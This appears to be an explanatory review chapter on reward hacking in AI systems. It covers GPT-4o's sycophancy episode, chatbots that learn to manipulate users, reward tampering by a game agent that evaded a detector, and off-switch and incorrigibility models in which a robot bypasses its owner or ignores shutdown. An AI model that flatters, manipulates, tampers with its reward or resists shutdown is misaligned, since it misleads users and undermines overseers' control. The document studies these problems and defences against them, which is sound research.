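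The researchers built a simulation in which manipulation earns high ratings, so it is not very surprising that the models learned to manipulate. The targeting and the failures of the filters are more informative. The models were small by current standards, although Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Most conversations had only one or two turns. The study shows that such targeting can happen but does not measure how common it is.

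Later evidence from real users supports part of the mechanism. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe type, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier ones.

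Real ratings can therefore reward this kind of behaviour. The study doesn't show that Claude had learned to target anyone, and it covers only people who chose to leave a rating. Some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it, feeling that the words were not their own. A thumbs-up given when the message was drafted would not have recorded their regret.

### The GPT-4o update

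On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

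A small change in weights can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a policy trained to the optimum with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting model. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the share of endorsing answers by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

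where the averages are over the starting model's answers and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker drift penalty. If every endorsing answer earns $\Delta$ more than every correcting one, the odds of an endorsing answer grow by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores answers that endorse a false belief 0.5 lower than answers that don't, and users' thumbs score them 1 higher. With weight $w$ on the thumbs and $1-w$ on the primary reward, $\Delta = 1.5w - 0.5$. Let $\beta$ be 10, and suppose the starting model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time. Training lowers that share to 3% at $w = 0.2$, but raises it to 40% at $w = 0.4$ and 75% at $w = 0.5$. A thumbs signal that is harmless at one weight can therefore outweigh the primary reward at a slightly higher one.

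Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score answers to questions in which the user suggested or defended something false. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its offline test results generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH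 felt off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on a reward based on users' ratings because it measured much the same thing.

Some users complained almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

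The company promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first and publish known limitations.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Either way, the speed of events suggests that the update mostly exploited a taste for flattery that users already had. Signs that a chatbot may change its users came later. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported another backlash when OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, by which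 time 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it daily. Months of conversation may have made them attached to it, or they may have wanted such a companion from the start.

### When users are the better check

In April 2025, users caught a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, which supports an argument made by the team behind Cursor's live training that people who need their work done will notice cheating. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender in the Kuaishou app, also argues that direct user signals resist reward hacking better than a learned reward model does. In A/B tests, training on direct signals raised time in the app more than training on the reward model did (0.299% versus 0.269%), but raised follows less (2.0% versus 7.3%). Direct signals avoid a reward model's prediction errors, but neither time in the app nor follows shows whether viewers were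 glad to have spent the extra time.

User feedback is a good corrective when the user can judge the outcome before rating it, suffers the consequences of a failure, and reports that failure in a form that reaches training.

| Case | Can the user judge it in time? | Who bears the cost? | What reaches training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes on its first run | Yes | The user | A complaint or a reversed edit |
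| A booking never went through | Not until later | The user | Praise, unless a later rating can replace it |
| The chatbot flatters a bad business plan | Rarely | The user, later | Praise |
| The chatbot writes a persuasive but misleading advert | Yes | The readers | Praise |
| A reply makes the user give up on the product | Yes | The user | Nothing |

The GPT-4o complaints fit these conditions. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A user who knows their idea is bad can judge such an answer at once, but one who believes in the idea probably can't, and may press thumbs-up. The two users learn different things from similar answers, and a system trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gets most of its feedback from users who believe in their ideas.

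### Limiting the user's influence

The simplest fix is to give user signals a low weight. In Meta's test, using a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to under 5% and avoided the repeated goodbyes. But the share of messages with "bye" still nearly tripled, so the lower weight reduced the reward hacking without removing the incentive. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is also highly helpful. This would prevent hearts from making up for an unhelpful answer, as enough of them can under a weighted sum.

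Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such answers more common. In the example with $w = 0.4$, this penalty is 0.1, equal to the advantage those answers had. The method requires a detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the method in a full training run, but they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers.

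Another way to weaken the loop is to use independent raters, who didn't write the prompt. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, since users with a false belief tend to prefer answers that share it. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. Independent raters may still share the user's false belief, and they can't tell whether the advice worked. A company could ask users for facts, such as whether the booking existed when they arrived, and ask other people to judge the quality of the answer.

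### Waiting for long-term satisfaction

OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, it said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

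Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they don't necessarily reflect long-term satisfaction. The sycophantic HH did well on daily returns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, frequent returns were a poor sign that a user was doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

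A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the ratings. Suppose a clickbait headline gets a rating of 1.0 today but lowers the reader's ratings to 0.3 on each of the next two days, while honest headlines get 0.7 every day. Clickbait has the higher total after one day, but after three days it has 1.6 to the honest headlines' 2.1. With Bob, the effect is reversed, because the agent converts him if it looks three steps ahead but leaves him alone if it looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

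They therefore compare rules for deciding whose ratings should count. This resembles combining different people's ratings, except that the people are earlier and later versions of one user. The table applies some of these rules to a case where Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Ratings that count | Best policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment, over three or more steps | Convert him | Rewards profitable influence |
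| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even in one step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Those of every Bob who could exist, each of whom must prefer the policy to inaction or be indifferent | Leave him alone | May rule out useful influence |

The last rule is the most cautious, but some products are meant to influence people. A tutor or therapy chatbot that leaves its users exactly as they were has failed. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for fast food and later asks it to order some. If Alice would rate the order as worse than doing nothing, either when she made the first request or when she made the second, the rule forbids it. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, but here it means following her earlier request over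 her later one.

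## What reward data alone cannot show

Bob's ratings are as sincere after his conversion as before it, and the ratings alone can't establish which of them a recommender ought to serve. Simpler signals have the same problem. The robot with the short-circuited sensor receives a perfect score in the shower that looks exactly like a score for perfect work. Everitt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions, and they identified some that help.

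### A world and its mirror image

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, adds the corruption function $C$ described earlier to an ordinary MDP. This function turns each state's true reward $\dot R(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, into the observed reward $\hat R(s)$. Nothing indicates which observed rewards are corrupt. The agent's regret in a given world is how much less true reward it collects over $t$ steps than the best policy for that world would.

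Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 when the robot vacuums. Two very different worlds would produce these readings:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the shower breaks the sensor | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vacuuming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the mirror world, the shower reading is right and the sensor overrates vacuuming. Over 100 steps, a robot that always vacuums has a regret of 0 if the shower breaks the sensor, but 80 in the mirror world. A robot that always showers has the opposite results. A robot that splits its time evenly between the two has a regret of 40 in both worlds, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret.

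The general proof builds such a pair for every world.

1. Take any world with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C$. Give its mirror image the true reward $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$.
2. Both worlds show the agent the same rewards, because $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. Any policy therefore behaves the same way in both.
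3. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. If the policy collects a total of $G$ in the original world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror image.
4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original world. The policy's regret there is $M - G$. The best total in the mirror image is $t - m$, so the regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$.
5. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more.

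The largest $M - m$ among the original worlds is the most regret that any policy could have in any of the worlds. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of that. This bound holds for any number of steps, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. Everitt and colleagues don't find this one surprising, because it allows every possible corruption function, including ones that leave the observed reward unrelated to the true reward. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the designer must specify how the two rewards are related. In both the shower and the boat race, they differ greatly at times, so the designer can't make the obvious assumption that the difference is always small.

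### Why a Bayesian agent still fails

A more careful agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward. It would start with a probability for each possible world, update these probabilities as it explores, and maximise expected *true* reward. It would avoid the shower if its probabilities made a perfect reading there suspect.

Everitt and colleagues show that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are wrong. After visiting them all, the agent settles on whichever state its prior makes most promising, say the one that reads 1. But the readings would be the same if that state were truly worth 0.01 and the state that reads 0.01 were truly worth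 1, in which case the agent would lose 0.99 per step forever. An agent that distrusts the highest reading might choose the state that reads 0.99 instead, but a different pair of wrong readings would cause a similar loss.

A Bayesian can fairly object that this is a worst case. If two faulty readings fell on random states, they would hit the state the agent prefers only 2% of the time, and an agent with an accurate prior does as well on average as any agent can. But in the shower and the boat race, the faults did not fall at random, and the inflated readings made the agent prefer the affected states.

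### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward of the shower only while standing in it, so the broken sensor is the only evidence about the shower. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether robots should take showers. In this example only the shower distorts what the robot receives:

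| Where the robot is | Report on the shower | Report on vacuuming the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 |

If the robot knows that at most one room distorts its reports, it can trust a value that two rooms report, since that value could be wrong only if both rooms were faulty. An ordinary reward learner would see only the shower's and the kitchen's reports on themselves, which are both 1.

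More generally, if at most $q$ places are corrupt and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than $2q$ places, a majority vote gives the true reward. Observing the reward from one place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if either condition holds for every state, the agent learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret per step then goes to zero.

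The guarantee holds only if the error depends on the robot's location, as it does when water gets into a sensor. It does not cover an owner's false belief that showers are good for robots, because the owner will give the same answer in every room.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) implements the idea with a small change to standard algorithms. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor for feedback on the other, and updates the policy using only that feedback.

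Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 5 to whatever score the agent then receives. The policy chooses each half the time. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 5, so training favours tampering. With separate draws, half of all answers carry the extra 5, whichever action they concern. Questions about working then average 3.5 and questions about tampering 2.5, so training favours working. In the policy-gradient update, with $k$ as the action asked about, $\delta(k)$ its approval score and $c$ the distortion,

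$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is zero, so the distortion cancels just as a baseline does.

In the experiment, the agent collected apples in a 3D game. The game stored each reward as the distance between two blocks in the room, and the agent could push these blocks.

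| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with rewards that the blocks don't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

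The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The detector missed the tampering because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time.

Much of the improvement came before decoupling was added. The approval agents take whichever action the supervisor scores highest now, so they have no incentive to seek out blocks to push. This approach requires a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of each action. The simulated supervisor could, because Uesato and colleagues built it from an agent trained on the true rewards. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every score equally. A chatbot that persuades its user to enjoy flattery raises the score of flattery in particular, so the distortion does not cancel out.

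### Picking at random among good options

If an agent has no second source of feedback, it can still protect itself by quantilising, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the highest. Suppose that 20 of 100 states have true rewards of at least 0.9, and one other state is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The sensor reads the other 99 states correctly. An agent that chooses at random among the 21 states with observed rewards of at least 0.9 has a 1 in 21 chance of choosing the corrupt one.

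| Number of top-rated states in the draw | Average true reward, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 (maximising) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 21 | 0.857 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.18 |

With 21 states in the draw, the agent picks one of the 20 good ones with probability 20/21, so its average true reward is 20/21 × 0.9 = 0.857. A smaller draw makes the corrupt state more likely to be picked, while a larger one includes mediocre states. Because the agent stays in the state it draws, the average combines robots that do well with about one in 21 that would still never leave the shower.

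Everitt and colleagues tested this on a 25-cell grid with one corrupt cell. With four good cells worth 0.9 each, Q-learning had an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with almost the same observed reward. With only one good cell, the quantilising agents' average true reward depended heavily on the minimum reading a cell needed to enter the draw. It was 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2 and 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8.

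Adding randomness to an agent's actions in the usual ways doesn't offer this protection. If 99 doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that opens doors at random will usually end up in the shower. The agent has to choose at random among the places the reward comes from instead. In tasks where the agent must keep moving, this requires finding policies that collect their rewards in different states, and the version that does this is far too slow for practical use.

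*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a harder problem. The designer has to choose how selective the draw is, and making it more selective seems to improve performance until it suddenly fails. In the table, going from 21 states to two can only raise the average *observed* reward, but the guaranteed true reward falls by almost half. A designer who uses the observed reward to set the selectivity will therefore move back towards maximising.

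### Reading a reward function as a clue

Engineers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot for a place with dirt paths and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass, but it doesn't mention lava because she never imagined the robot would meet any.

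The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well in the setting she had in mind. If $w$ is a set of weights that might express her true goal, and $\tilde\phi$ counts what the robot encounters when it follows her written reward $\tilde w$ in the training environment, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done by the same standard. The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the exponent. $Z(w)$ doesn't depend on that weight either, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

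Suppose the direct route takes five moves and crosses one lava cell, the detour takes nine moves, and each move has a reward of −1. Taken literally, Alice's reward gives −5 for the direct route and −9 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. Now suppose the robot considers weights of −20, 0 and +20 for lava, all equally likely. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward still drives into the lava. If it plans for the worst weight instead, the direct route is worth −25, so it takes the detour. Planning for the worst weight is similar to the $k$-of-$N$ rule that made the plant-watering robot leave strange plants alone.

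In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The problem was harder when the written reward used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold. The method needs a prior that includes something close to Alice's true goal, and it assumes her mistakes follow a simple random pattern. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must also know which other reward functions she could have written and how it would have behaved under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will eventually have to ask her questions.

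### Working for someone whose goal is uncertain

*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant share a reward function. The human knows the function's parameters, and the assistant has to infer them from what the human does. The paper applies this approach to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game.

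*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a small assistance game to show why uncertainty can make a robot accept correction. Suppose a robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth +10 if they are rubbish (probability 0.7) and −50 if the owner needs them. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide whether to stop it, and the owner always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot gains by leaving the off switch alone.

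This result weakens when the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring to her is worth 2.6. At 40%, deferring is worth −1.8, and the robot does better to switch itself off. If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 10 and deferring to an owner who errs 20% of the time is worth 8, so it bypasses her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, with a fallible human, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

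The robot's uncertainty also has to cover the right possibilities. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so a robot whose prior rules out the owner's real goal will explain away every objection she makes. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a bug gives the robot a faulty reward function in 5% of cases, and each of those cases loses 50. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 that the game can earn. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the button. The button can help if the engineers hard-code the robot to obey it.

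A wrong model of how the owner behaves can do similar damage, because what the robot infers from an action depends on what she would have done with other goals (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a faulty sensor makes the owner always seem to choose to stay in one room. The robot considers a broken sensor less likely than a preference for the room, so it stays there forever, although she wants to be elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues found this trap harder to build than the one in the shower, and they take that as a sign that assistance games may be less vulnerable.

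*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the framework itself. An assistant can be unsure *which* utility function a person has and still assume that she has one. If some of her values are incomparable, as in the earlier objections to the completeness axiom, observing her more will not reveal how she trades them off.

### When a question is worth its cost

The robot could also stack the papers neatly, which is worth 2 whether or not they are rubbish. Or it could ask the owner whether she needs them, which uses 1 unit of her time and patience. If she answers correctly, the robot throws the papers away when they are rubbish and stacks them otherwise. With a 0.7 chance of rubbish, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6.

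| Chance the papers are rubbish | Throw away | Stack | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −44 | 2 | 1.8 | Stack |
| 0.70 | −8 | 2 | 6.6 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 2 | 8.92 | Throw away |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let $V(b)$ be the value of the best action under the agent's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ its beliefs after hearing answer $y$ to question $q$. The agent should ask if

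$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question. At a probability of 0.7, the left side is 7.6 − 2 = 5.6, so any cost below 5.6 justifies asking. At 0.99 it is only 0.52.

The rule accounts for the stakes, unlike a fixed confidence threshold. At a probability of 0.9, asking is worth 8.2. If the penalty for throwing away needed papers is 50, acting at once is worth only 4, so the robot should ask. If the penalty is 5, acting is worth 8.5, so the robot should act, even though its confidence is the same. Dong and colleagues had language models apply the rule to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

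*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to planning household tasks. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. A language model played the users, and the assistant had to predict their answers with a separate model. This makes the test more realistic, but real people might be less patient or less clear.

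They also let users correct the assistant after it acted, and the assistant often calculated that asking first had no benefit. If the owner can have her papers taken out of the bin and stacked for a total penalty of 2, a wrong guess is worth 0 instead of −50. Acting at once is then worth 7, compared with 6.6 for asking.

The weak point is $c$, because the user's irritation is as hard to measure as any other reward. Composer asked too many questions because its reward in effect set $c$ to zero. A question is also worthless if the answer is too unreliable to change what the robot does. If the owner gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, the papers are needed in about 16% of the cases where she calls them rubbish. Throwing them away is then worth 0.7, so the robot should stack them whatever she says, and asking is pointless.

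### Discounting doubtful rewards

A cheaper approach is to lower the value of any action whose reward seems uncertain. Singha's method trains several value networks and collects several raters' scores, and ranks actions by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between networks, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between raters, and the other symbols are adjustable weights. If the shower has an estimate of 10 and the weighted disagreement is 4, it scores 10/5 = 2. The kitchen, with an estimate of 4 and a disagreement of 0.2, scores 3.3 and wins. For negative estimates the formula works backwards, because dividing −10 by 5 gives −2, so disagreement makes a bad action look better.

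In the test behind the reported 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, visits to trap cells over 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274, but an agent that stood still would also have avoided the traps. The average reward per episode fell too, from 166 to 1.2. Most of that drop was intended, since each visit to a trap gave a reward of 4. But reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal either.

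Singha assumes that the reward error grows with the disagreement between networks, and distributional preference learning relies on a similar assumption. The assumption is false for the shower. The sensor always reads 1 there, so networks trained on its readings will all learn to predict 1, whether or not that reading is correct.

### Checking the raters

If most raters make the same mistake, comparing them with one another will favour the mistake. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose comparing each rater with an independent check instead. The check might be a safety rule or a known fact, and it doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. The agent starts by trusting all raters equally. On a random 10% or so of steps, it obtains the check's value $z$ and updates the weight of each rater $m$, who gave the score $y_m$:

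$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the scores as its reward.

Suppose eight of ten raters are biased, so they start with four times the total weight of the honest two. If their scores are on average 1 further from the check than the honest raters' scores, and $\eta$ is 0.5, ten checks reduce the ratio to $4e^{-5} = 0.027$, which leaves the biased raters with under 3% of the weight. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the biased raters' influence shrinks exponentially as long as every honest rater agrees with the check more closely on average than every biased one.

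They tested the method with 80% of raters biased. In a small grid, the biased raters praised a worthless "candy" square and understated the danger of lava. Agents that used the mean or median score headed for the candy, while the new method found the policy that was actually best. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, most raters penalised speed. The ordinary agent learned to stand still, while the agent using the new method hopped roughly as well as one trained on the true reward. A third test, with ten options to choose from, included the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's reliability from how often raters agree. It did very well when 20% of raters were biased but failed once biased raters were the majority.

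The hopping result is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's text describes the check in that test as a simpler test of forward progress, but its list of settings gives the check as the true reward itself. Checking 10% of 50,000 steps would then supply about 5,000 true rewards, which a designer could train on directly. In the grid, the check covered only lava. It exposed the biased raters because they misjudged both the lava and the candy. Raters who misjudged only the candy would have kept their influence.

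When every rater was biased, the method did no better than plain averaging. Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as a safe failure in which trust in all raters falls to zero. But the published algorithm rescales the trust scores to total 1, so they can't all fall to zero, and whoever strays least from the check gets the most trust. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the need to design the checks by hand the method's main limitation. The corrections for faulty verifiers likewise depended on outside knowledge of the error rates.

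### Sources that share an error

Majority votes, panels of raters and independent checks help only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose three sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose a common cause makes all three wrong together 8% of the time, and their remaining errors are independent. Each source is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 8.1% of the time. Adding more sources affected by the same cause would not bring this below 8%.

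Different sources of reward data often err for the same reason. Language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine did. If an owner has a mistaken belief, her spoken answers, ratings and behaviour all reflect it. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result applies again in this case, because an agent cannot distinguish a world in which every source is right from one in which all are wrong in a consistent way.

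A useful extra source therefore has to fail for different reasons. When the robot is in the shower, its owner could check the short-circuited sensor by weighing the dust bag, which would be empty. The weight would still be a poor reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust so that it can collect it again.
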